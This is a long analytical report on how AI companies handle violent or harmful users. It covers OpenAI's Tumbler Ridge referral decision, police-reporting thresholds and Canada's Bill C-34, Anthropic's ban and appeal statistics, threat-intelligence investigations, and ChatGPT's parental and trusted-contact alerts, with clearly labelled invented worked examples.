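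## Threats of violence in ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge case

Blocking an answer can stop a user who needs technical help from the model. It does much less to stop someone who already has a gun and only talks to ChatGPT about using it. In such cases, OpenAI has to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, it decided not to report a user who, about eight months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia.

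### How OpenAI decides whom to report

In April 2026, after the attack, OpenAI published the process outlined in the first section. After the first human review, investigators look more closely at a limited subset of cases and assess the overall risk using structured criteria. The company then notifies the police only if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI bans a user for breaking its rules, and the evidence for that is in the conversation, but a referral depends on a forecast of what the user will do offline. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user.

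OpenAI can refer a user if it judges the danger credible and imminent, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a date. For example, someone might write for weeks about his hatred of former colleagues and mention that he has bought a rifle, but never say when he would use it. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The published description leaves out the structured criteria, how many cases reach investigators, how long each step may take and who makes the final decision.

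Two investigators could read the same conversation and disagree about whether a risk is imminent, whereas the NHS app used a numerical threshold, so phones with the same data always gave the same result.

### The case by date

The Wall Street Journal revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI staff had discussed the user months before the attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Journal's report. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister.

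| Date | What happened | According to |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over several days, a user describes gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | An automated system detects the account and sends it to human review | O’Leary |
| June 2025 | About a dozen employees discuss the posts, and some urge senior managers to contact Canadian police | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account without telling the police | O’Leary |
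| "Several months" before the letter | OpenAI starts work with outside experts on its referral criteria | O’Leary |
| 10 February 2026 | The user, aged 18, kills eight people and wounds at least 25, then apparently kills herself | The Decoder |
| After the attack | OpenAI contacts the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | The Decoder |
| 24 February 2026 | Four federal ministers question OpenAI in Ottawa | O’Leary |
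| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI writes that it would now refer the same account to the police | O’Leary |

The user had returned to ChatGPT after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only once her name was public.

OpenAI maintains that in June 2025 it saw no "credible and imminent planning", so the case fell below its threshold. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the company also argued more generally that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police turned up unannounced at their door.

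According to the press account, some employees disagreed with the decision. It is unclear from the account how many of the dozen wanted to call the police, or whether they thought the case met the company's test or thought the test was wrong.

Families of victims sued OpenAI in spring 2026, alleging that it knew from the conversations that the user was planning violence. As of June, these claims were unproven and no court had found the company liable (The Next Web, *Canada wants to ban under-16s from social media*). Later suits allege that staff recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In September, British Columbia also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit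 from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

### Which step failed

The software flagged the account, people read the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed them. More reviewers, or more alert ones, would probably have made no difference in this case. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with disturbing chats, which suggests that overload may have delayed other cases.

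OpenAI decided not to tell the police, and there are two competing explanations for that decision. The company says its staff applied the threshold in place at the time. The plaintiffs in later lawsuits allege that the people closest to the evidence wanted to call the police, but a team responsible for the company's public and political relations stopped them.

Looser criteria should fix the problem if the threshold was at fault. But if managers with other priorities overruled the investigators, they could do so again under any criteria, so the company would have to change who makes the decision. It could, for example, involve outsiders. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, mentions reports that Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

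The requirement that a danger be imminent has received too little attention. Even if an investigator had known in June 2025 that the user would attack the following February, they could still have concluded that the risk was not imminent. A company that bans such a user also loses its best chance to notice when the plan becomes more definite.

It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, says the attack could have been prevented, but Newsday reported that police had already dealt with the shooter over her mental health, and that contact did not prevent it. A police visit in the summer of 2025 might have led to treatment or a search for weapons, or officers might have found nothing they could act on.

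### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's criteria still include the words "imminent" and "credible", but a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI's statement supports the view that the threshold was decisive, because the evidence is the same and only the criteria have changed. But OpenAI made it after learning what the user had done, and while ministers were threatening to legislate. The Logic reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser had warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not do so quickly. A fairer test would be to give investigators old cases with known outcomes, mixed with similar ones that ended harmlessly, and see which they refer.

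It is also unclear when the new criteria took effect. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about this. If the criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI had several weeks or months to reopen the June case, but it apparently applied them only to new flags.

In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He then said the company would review earlier cases and report them to the RCMP where its new standards required it. A spokesperson told the technology site BetaKit about other changes but did not confirm the review of earlier cases (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

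Taken literally, the request could mean reviewing every flag again. The invented company in the first section produces about 3.7 million flags a year, so at ten minutes each this would take about 614,000 hours. It would make more sense to reopen only the cases that investigators had examined and decided not to refer. At 20 cases a day and an hour each, a year's cases would take 7,300 hours, or about a year's work for four people.

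OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated detectors. In October 2026 it announced milder measures. If a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat automatically, and after several such chats OpenAI may temporarily pause the account (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). A pause harms a novelist much less than a police visit would, so the company can use it on weaker evidence, but it doesn't alert anyone who could intervene in person.

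### What police did with the referrals

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. It said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges.

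Authorities in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation.

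The dates imply that the man went into custody around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and it is not one of the 200. The other story was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking can involve serious threats, but the label alone does not show that there was a plot to be disrupted.

The Brazilian case may well be a success, since police intervened before anyone was hurt. It also shows how much harm a mistaken referral could do, because 54 days in custody is far worse than losing an account. The lawyer's complaint about missing replies matters for the same reason. If a user writes "then I shoot him", the chatbot's replies may show whether the line was part of a story.

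OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, but the company has not committed to publishing particular figures. To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how many cases investigators examined, how many they referred to the police, and in how many referrals the police found a real danger. OpenAI can supply the last figure only if police forces tell it what they found.

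### Should the threshold be lower?

Global News quotes Eby as saying that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". He wants a national minimum that applies to all of them. Supporters of a lower threshold can also point out that a missed killer does irreversible harm, while most mistaken referrals presumably end with an awkward conversation. On this view, a company should make a referral if

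chance of an attack × chance that police can prevent it × harm prevented > harm to the user from police contact + cost of police time

An attack does so much harm that even a small chance of one can justify a referral to police. But the chance that police can prevent it also matters. If officers have no legal power to act on an alarming but lawful conversation, a referral may achieve very little, however dangerous the user is.

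Suppose a company's investigators examine 20,000 users a year, of whom 20 will try to kill someone. (All these numbers are invented, except that 800 referrals a year is close to OpenAI's recent rate.)

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users referred | 800 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Of these, future attackers | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Precision | 1% | 0.35% | |

If police can stop one in four of the attackers they hear about, the lower threshold prevents an extra 1.5 attacks a year. Preventing each one takes about 2,100 extra referrals. If a referral takes ten hours of police time, that is about 21,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 officers. Many people would accept that much police work to prevent a killing. The effect on the roughly 2,100 people police would investigate is harder to justify, because almost none of them were going to hurt anyone.

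Police could reduce the number of visits by first checking their own records. The company sees only what a user types into its chatbot, whereas the police may know of earlier threats or mental health crises. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the shooter's history with the police and her violent chats might have caused more concern together than either did separately. The shooter had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, which OpenAI had no reason to know about.

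If a ten-minute records check selected a tenth of the extra referrals for a visit, including half of the future attackers among those referred, each attack prevented would require about 430 visits instead of 2,100, and about 5,000 hours of police time instead of 21,000. But the company would have to send the police about 4,300 people's conversations for each attack prevented, twice as many as without the check, because the check would miss half of the attackers.

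#### The privacy objection

A records check therefore does not address objections to the disclosure itself. Geist (2026) raises such an objection in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, arguing that making chatbot companies legally responsible for reporting what users write in private would encourage them to watch their users more closely, and that a low standard could expose innocent people to police investigations or worse. He adds that the same logic would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, since technology companies handle almost everything people write.

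Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge user would have been better than only banning her. He thinks we should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. This is a reasonable standard for assigning blame, but a company can follow its rules perfectly even when the rules are wrong.

Owen and Hayes want more regulation than Geist does, but they warn against making police reports the main remedy. Compulsory reporting would require companies to disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It would also take effect only at the last moment, whereas better chatbot design might have helped earlier. They think OpenAI's worry about frightening young people was "not entirely unreasonable", but they don't think a company should settle the matter by itself.

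A lower threshold could also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people the chatbot might have directed to a crisis line. Police could receive more referrals than they can check, as child abuse investigators already do with reports from technology companies.

These objections are stronger against some ways of lowering the threshold than others. If a company referred people on weaker evidence that they mean what they write, it would add many referrals, because angry or morbid conversations are far more common than serious plans. If it still required credible evidence but no longer required the threat to be imminent, it would probably add far fewer, and police would have time to make enquiries before deciding whether to approach anyone. Dropping the imminence requirement therefore looks easier to justify than accepting weaker evidence, although nobody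 outside OpenAI can tell how many referrals either change would add without figures from the company.

### Canada's proposed rules

Canadian privacy law does not require private companies to report alarming behaviour to the police. The government's response to Tumbler Ridge is part of a wider online safety bill, introduced on 10 June 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and cover large chatbot services as well as social media. The rules could also apply to smaller chatbots if the government considered them a significant risk.

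The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, what information it should provide and how to send it. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This wording does not mention imminence. It also seems to require less certainty than "reasonable grounds to believe", the phrase the bill uses for a company's final decision to keep certain sexual content offline. The Commission could still decide that companies should notify the police about only some of this content, and it would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

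These guidelines would not amount to a duty to report. The bill does not list notifying the police among chatbot companies' duties, so a company that ignored the guidelines would probably not be penalized for that alone. Penalties under the bill can reach 3% of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater. The bill does allow further regulations on how companies must respond when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and the Commission might use them to require some notifications.

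Chatbots would, however, have to act if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available. The same would apply to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. This step needs no reviewer and sends nothing to the police, so false alarms do much less harm, but it depends on the user being willing to contact the service.

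The bill does not require companies to search for harmful content. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* presents this as a protection for free expression. But it also gives companies a reason to monitor less, as the US law on child abuse images does. A company that monitors carefully will find more conversations that it should report, and may face lawsuits over those it does not report. OpenAI's critics learned of the June 2025 decision only because OpenAI had a system that detected the account.

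Parliament may still change these provisions. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) wrote that the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. He expected the proposed ban on social media accounts for under-16s to be difficult to defend at the hearings. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he appeared before the committee later that month. As of 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca still expected changes to the bill (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

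The bill would make companies disclose more than OpenAI does now. Each would have to give the Commission its criteria for notifying the police, if it has any, along with the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Companies would also have to report how many user complaints they received about the chatbot, but not how many conversations their own monitors flagged or their staff reviewed. Unless the Commission adds these figures by regulation, it will not know how many people a company considered reporting but did not report.

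## Automated bans and human review on appeal

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge user's account. Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts a day, far too many to discuss each one this way. At this scale, a company can have software find violations and close accounts, with a person looking at the evidence only if the user appeals.

When software bans accounts and staff review only appeals, users decide which cases get human attention. Users who escape a ban don't appeal, so reviewers can correct wrongful bans but will never see the misuse that the software missed. A backlog of appeals leaves wrongly banned users without their accounts, whereas if staff had to review flags before the company acted, a backlog would let dangerous users keep theirs.

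### How far bans are automated

OpenAI gave its fullest description in its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that makes online services publish data on how they moderate content. OpenAI wrote that an automated system tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse. The individual violations were "typically" the result of manual review, though OpenAI did not say how often there were exceptions. The software was therefore often adding up judgements that people had already made, so the process was much less automatic than a ban based on a classifier alone. OpenAI also said that a person reviewed appeals against account closures.

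OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes warnings and blocked answers as the usual response, with bans only in "a very limited set of circumstances". Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI's main transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals.

Anthropic discloses how many accounts it bans but not how it decides which ones to ban. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that detect violations and enforce the rules in real time. Enforcement could mean steering an answer, blocking it or closing the account, and the company does not specify which of these the classifiers can do without human involvement. *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists reasons for a ban, including repeated violations and creating an account from an unsupported location, but does not state who or what makes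 the decision. Identity checks are probably the most automated route to a ban. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its systems can require proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling access or of being in an unsupported country, and accounts that fail the check lose access.

The volume also suggests that people do not review most bans one by one. Reviewing 63,000 bans a day at ten minutes each would take about 1,750 people working six hours every day of the week. But one person could close thousands of linked accounts with a single decision, so even a fully manual process might need far fewer reviewers.

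Microsoft has described another arrangement, in which employees may examine a case when the automated review's confidence is too low. These cases can include those of users who would never have appealed.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic has published figures for four half-years, starting with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025):

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned as a share of appeals |
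|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold.

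Part of the long-term rise in bans may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. In August 2025 it described the figure as covering violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it had added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The last two rows both use the wider description, so this change does not explain the jump between them. That jump might come from more users, more fraudulent accounts or stricter enforcement.

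The share of successful appeals tripled, possibly because the software made more mistakes, or because one faulty rule closed thousands of accounts that staff later restored together. Reviewers may also have become more lenient, or more of the wrongly banned users may have appealed. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, the company treats a significant change in complaint or overturn rates as a reason to re-examine an automated rule, and a rise from 3.3% to 10.6% would surely be significant.

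Reviewing bans only on appeal saves a lot of work. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes per case, handling them would take about 61 reviewers, compared with 1,750 for reviewing every ban. Even so, the company's help page on appeals says replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email. Anthropic does not state how many of the 398,000 appeals it had decided by the end of June. If a quarter were still undecided, users won about 14% of the rest.

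### Why the overturn rate is not a false positive rate

A false positive rate would be a share of all harmless accounts, most of which never had any trouble. The overturn rate is a share of appeals. It does not even give the share of bans that were wrong, because many wrongly banned users may never appeal. If reviewers never restore an account by mistake, then

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

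Neither share is public. Some invented values show how much they matter for the first half of 2026:

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | about 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 80% | about 260,000 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 50% | about 1.7 million | 15% |

All three rows fit the published figures. If Anthropic had 200 million harmless accounts (also an invented number), the middle row would imply a false positive rate of about 0.13%.

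People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Someone who depends on a paid account for work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone with a free account may just open another. A fraudster with 5,000 accounts may abandon them all, or appeal every ban with the same invented story. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, assumes that most of those who appealed were heavy users and developers. It concludes that appeals are almost useless because about nine in ten fail, but that is the failure rate we should expect if nine in ten of the appealed bans were correct.

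The same article accuses Anthropic of preferring to ban ten thousand innocent users rather than miss one guilty one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company therefore has a financial reason to avoid wrongly banning large customers, but this gives much less protection to someone with a free account.

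Anthropic also does not break the bans down by reason. Suppose 11 million were for accounts that resellers had created in bulk, and one in 1,000 of these bans was a mistake. Suppose the other 400,000 were for dangerous content, and one in five was a mistake. Then 0.8% of all bans would be mistakes, but the rate would be 20% among bans for dangerous content, which would include that of a scientist banned over a conversation about viruses.

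Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from users who say they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. Anthropic does not support use from Russia, but a Russian passport does not show that its holder lives there. If the complaints are accurate, some of these users may have been in countries where Claude is available.

Reviewers can also wrongly uphold or overturn a ban. In the OpenAI forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter called tanwe alleges that the company closed their account because they had pasted in security specialists' résumés, which contained terms such as "exploit development". The recruiter received a standard refusal and concluded that nobody had read the appeal, but a company may send the same text after a careful review. An OpenAI representative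 moved the case to a private support ticket, so the outcome is not public.

A company could measure its mistakes much better by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. Checking 1,000 bans at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, less than half a day's work for a team of 61. If reviewers found 23 mistakes, the true share of mistaken bans would probably lie between 1.5% and 3.4%. Separate samples for each ban reason would show whether one kind of ban was much less reliable than the others. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that people periodically check the output of its automated systems, but it did not publish the results.

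### What the European reports disclose

Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that companies use the EU's standard template to report the number of complaints, whether they upheld or reversed their decisions, and how they use automated tools. Anthropic and OpenAI put these data in separate spreadsheets. Neither company gives an error rate for account bans in the accompanying text.

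OpenAI's 2024 text gives only one result in its section on accuracy and possible errors. A model that checks text and images, and helps moderate custom versions of ChatGPT, improved by 42% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Readers cannot calculate the old or new error rate from a relative improvement, or tell from a better content classifier how many users lost their accounts unfairly.

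OpenAI says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it counts warnings as suspensions, and that it counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. Adding up the suspensions would therefore overstate how many people lost access. Anthropic's data cover only EU users from May to December 2025, and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, so they cannot explain the 11.4 million bans worldwide.

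Figures on ChatGPT should become more frequent, because very large search engines must report twice a year instead of once. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as one on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). In late 2025, Anthropic put its number of EU users well below the designation threshold of 45 million a month.

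Overturn rates on other platforms are higher. Agence Europe reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions in the EU over two years and won 30% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews social media decisions, ruled against the platforms more than three-quarters of the time, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That figure includes cases the user won because the platform never sent the disputed content. Many of these decisions concern single posts rather than whole accounts, so the higher rates do not show that Anthropic rejects too many appeals.

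### The few cases that get a full investigation

Anthropic also has a team that examines a small number of operations in depth. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators establish what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind it. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and may share the findings with governments and other companies.

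In September 2026 Anthropic described just over 40 cases that it had disrupted since December 2025, which it chose as the most notable rather than as typical misuse. Some of them show how differently a case can begin:

| Case | First lead | Known length of activity | What the investigation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | tip from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries | not stated | a link to a Russian influence organisation |
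| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | tip from OpenAI | not stated | the same user wrote disguised advertisements for shops |
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | a request that a classifier had blocked | not stated | a hidden platform serving dozens of researchers |
| Bird flu research | not stated | several weeks | plans to adapt the virus to mammals |
| Hacking of European political groups | not stated | a month | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached |

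Of the nine influence operations in the report, Anthropic found seven through its own detection or investigations and two through outside tips. Staff could not have found those two sooner by reading appeals, because users appeal only after a ban, and an undetected operation has not been banned.

In the chikungunya case, the classifier had blocked every exchange about the grant application. An automated system could have counted that as a success and taken no further action. Staff investigated further because the work was planned for a military research institute. They found that the platform disguised its users' location and sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

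Investigators can also connect accounts that look harmless on their own. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In another case, a company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. The company's instructions to Claude looked like normal role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

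Stolen accounts are a particular danger when a system bans users before a human reviews the case. The hacker who attacked European political groups used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. An automatic ban would have punished the victims of the theft. OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account that seems compromised, which stops the thief without accusing the owner.

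Investigation is slow compared with an attack. One criminal group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and in one attack it went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Bans also may not last. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

Even this much work does not always show whether a user is dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It says it banned two of them for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to prove than intent. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

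## Warnings sent to users, parents and trusted contacts

When an AI company bans a user or refers one to the police, trained people handle the consequences. ChatGPT also sends some warnings to people without that training, including parents of teenage users, friends of adult users, and the users themselves. Recipients can ignore the advice, as users of exposure notification apps could. Most of these warnings are about users who may harm themselves, but OpenAI also warns parents about violence and warns users who look for child sexual abuse material.

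### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental alerts on 29 September 2025. The parent and teenager must first link their accounts; either can propose the link, and the other must accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the parent gets an email, a text message and a phone alert.

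In July 2026 OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) extended the alerts to teenagers who lose their accounts over violent threats or acts of violence. Alerts about eating disorders followed in August. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives the present terms:

| Reason for the alert | Does a person review it first? |
|---|---|
| Serious concern about self-harm | yes |
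| Signs of disordered eating that could endanger health | yes |
| Account closed over conversations about violence | the process "may differ" |

The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may link to sources of support. It includes nothing from the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot provide a transcript. The company advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen, and help them contact a professional or someone they trust. Parents can also block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off some features.

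Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically applied protections called ChatGPT for Teens to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The alerts still require a linked parent account, so a teenager can have all the automatic protections even if OpenAI has no parent to alert.

### Trusted contacts for adults

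OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults in April 2026 and began rolling it out on 7 May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. The contact does not need a ChatGPT account.

At launch the feature covered self-harm in general. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* now describes the trigger as talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. The process has four steps:

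1. Software flags the conversation.
2. A message in ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact.
3. Trained reviewers assess the conversation, ideally within an hour.
4. If they find a serious concern, the contact receives a short notice.

The notice says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to get in touch. It also warns that the system may have misread the conversation. Like parental alerts, it includes no part of the chat. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests finding a private moment and asking plainly about suicide. Research has found that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. A contact who can't reach the user can try someone else close to the user. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe.

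Telling the user first gives them a chance to call their friend before the friend receives an automated notice. It also gives someone who wants no help a chance to remove the contact, which users can do at any time.

### Do the alerts arrive?

There seem to be no public figures on how many families have linked accounts, how many adults have a trusted contact, how many notices OpenAI has sent, how many were false alarms, or how often recipients acted on them. The best evidence comes from adults posing as teenagers.

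*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute concluded that alerts depended on an account's history rather than on how serious a message was.

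Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that the conversations on the new accounts lasted up to an hour. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource such as a helpline. Two alerts looks like very few, but dividing two by 251 does not give the recall, because one alert can cover a long conversation, and a message that deserves a helpline number does not always justify contacting a parent.

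OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have been over before the alerts were active. Linking can take several hours while the company checks the parent's identity, and it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour after that. Common Sense Media said some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but that may still fall within OpenAI's "several". The accounts that did produce alerts had a long history, so they could fit either explanation. Testers could distinguish between the two by linking an account, using it only for homework for a week, and then holding one explicit conversation about suicide.

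If the institute is right, the alerts will miss a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night of the crisis. Waiting for a pattern makes more sense for biological weapons, because OpenAI expects a dangerous user to need weeks of help.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a second test with a similar result. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a simulated child appeared to be in crisis. The group is not neutral, as it says its earlier research is helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety.

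Neither test shows whether the software missed the conversations or the reviewers dismissed them. Testers could learn more from an adult account with a trusted contact, because a message appears whenever a conversation goes to review. If no message appears, the software did not flag the conversation. If the message appears but no notice follows, the reviewers have probably dismissed the case or not yet reached it.

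### Human review within an hour

Suppose that software flags 600 teenagers' conversations a day and that 60 of them are serious. If OpenAI alerted every parent, 540 families would receive a false alarm. The company could ask its reviewers to be strict or lenient (all the numbers are invented):

| | No review | Strict review | Lenient review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases that reviewers confirm | – | 80% | 95% |
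| Other cases that reviewers confirm by mistake | – | 5% | 20% |
| Correct alerts a day | 60 | 48 | 57 |
| False alerts a day | 540 | 27 | 108 |
| Precision | 10% | 64% | 35% |

Lenient review reaches nine more teenagers in danger but also needlessly frightens 81 more families. OpenAI said at launch that it would rather alert a parent who turns out to have no cause for worry than stay silent, which favours leniency.

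Review also delays warnings. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported in 2025 that alerts would probably come hours after a worrying conversation. Meeting the later promise of one hour requires a good deal of spare capacity. In the invented example of 600 flags a day, an average of 25 arrive each hour, and five reviewers who spend ten minutes on each flag can clear 30 an hour. If 100 flags arrive in one hour, perhaps after a celebrity's suicide, the team will have a backlog of 70 at the end of it. Even if arrivals then return to normal, the team will miss the one-hour target for about the next eight hours.

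### Warnings about child sexual abuse material

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a warning for users who look for child sexual abuse material, a milder response than an immediate report and ban. According to Newsroom America, the warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the user to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, although specialist support stays available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

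The user can ignore the advice but cannot avoid the day-long pause. If the software has misunderstood someone, such as a survivor describing their own abuse, losing access for a day harms them much less than a ban and a report would. But a dangerous user gets ChatGPT back the next day and has learned what triggers the warning. A warning presumably cannot replace a report that the law requires, such as one for an upload of known abuse images.

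OpenAI consulted two organisations that work to prevent abuse, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, and academic researchers who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. It also advises developers who build on its models to show such warnings.

#### Measuring whether a warning works

A company could test the warning by refusing every request for abuse material but showing the full warning to only half of the users, chosen at random. It would then compare how many in each group tried again over the following months, leaving out the first 24 hours, when users whose accounts are paused can't try again on the same account. The difference might overstate the warning's benefit, because some of those who stopped may have moved to another service.

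Another ChatGPT message suggests that teenagers take a break after long use. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that nearly half of the teenagers who saw this reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its approach is working, but the article gives no figure for a comparison group of similar teenagers who saw no reminder. If 40% would have stopped within five minutes without the reminder, it changed the behaviour of fewer than one in ten.

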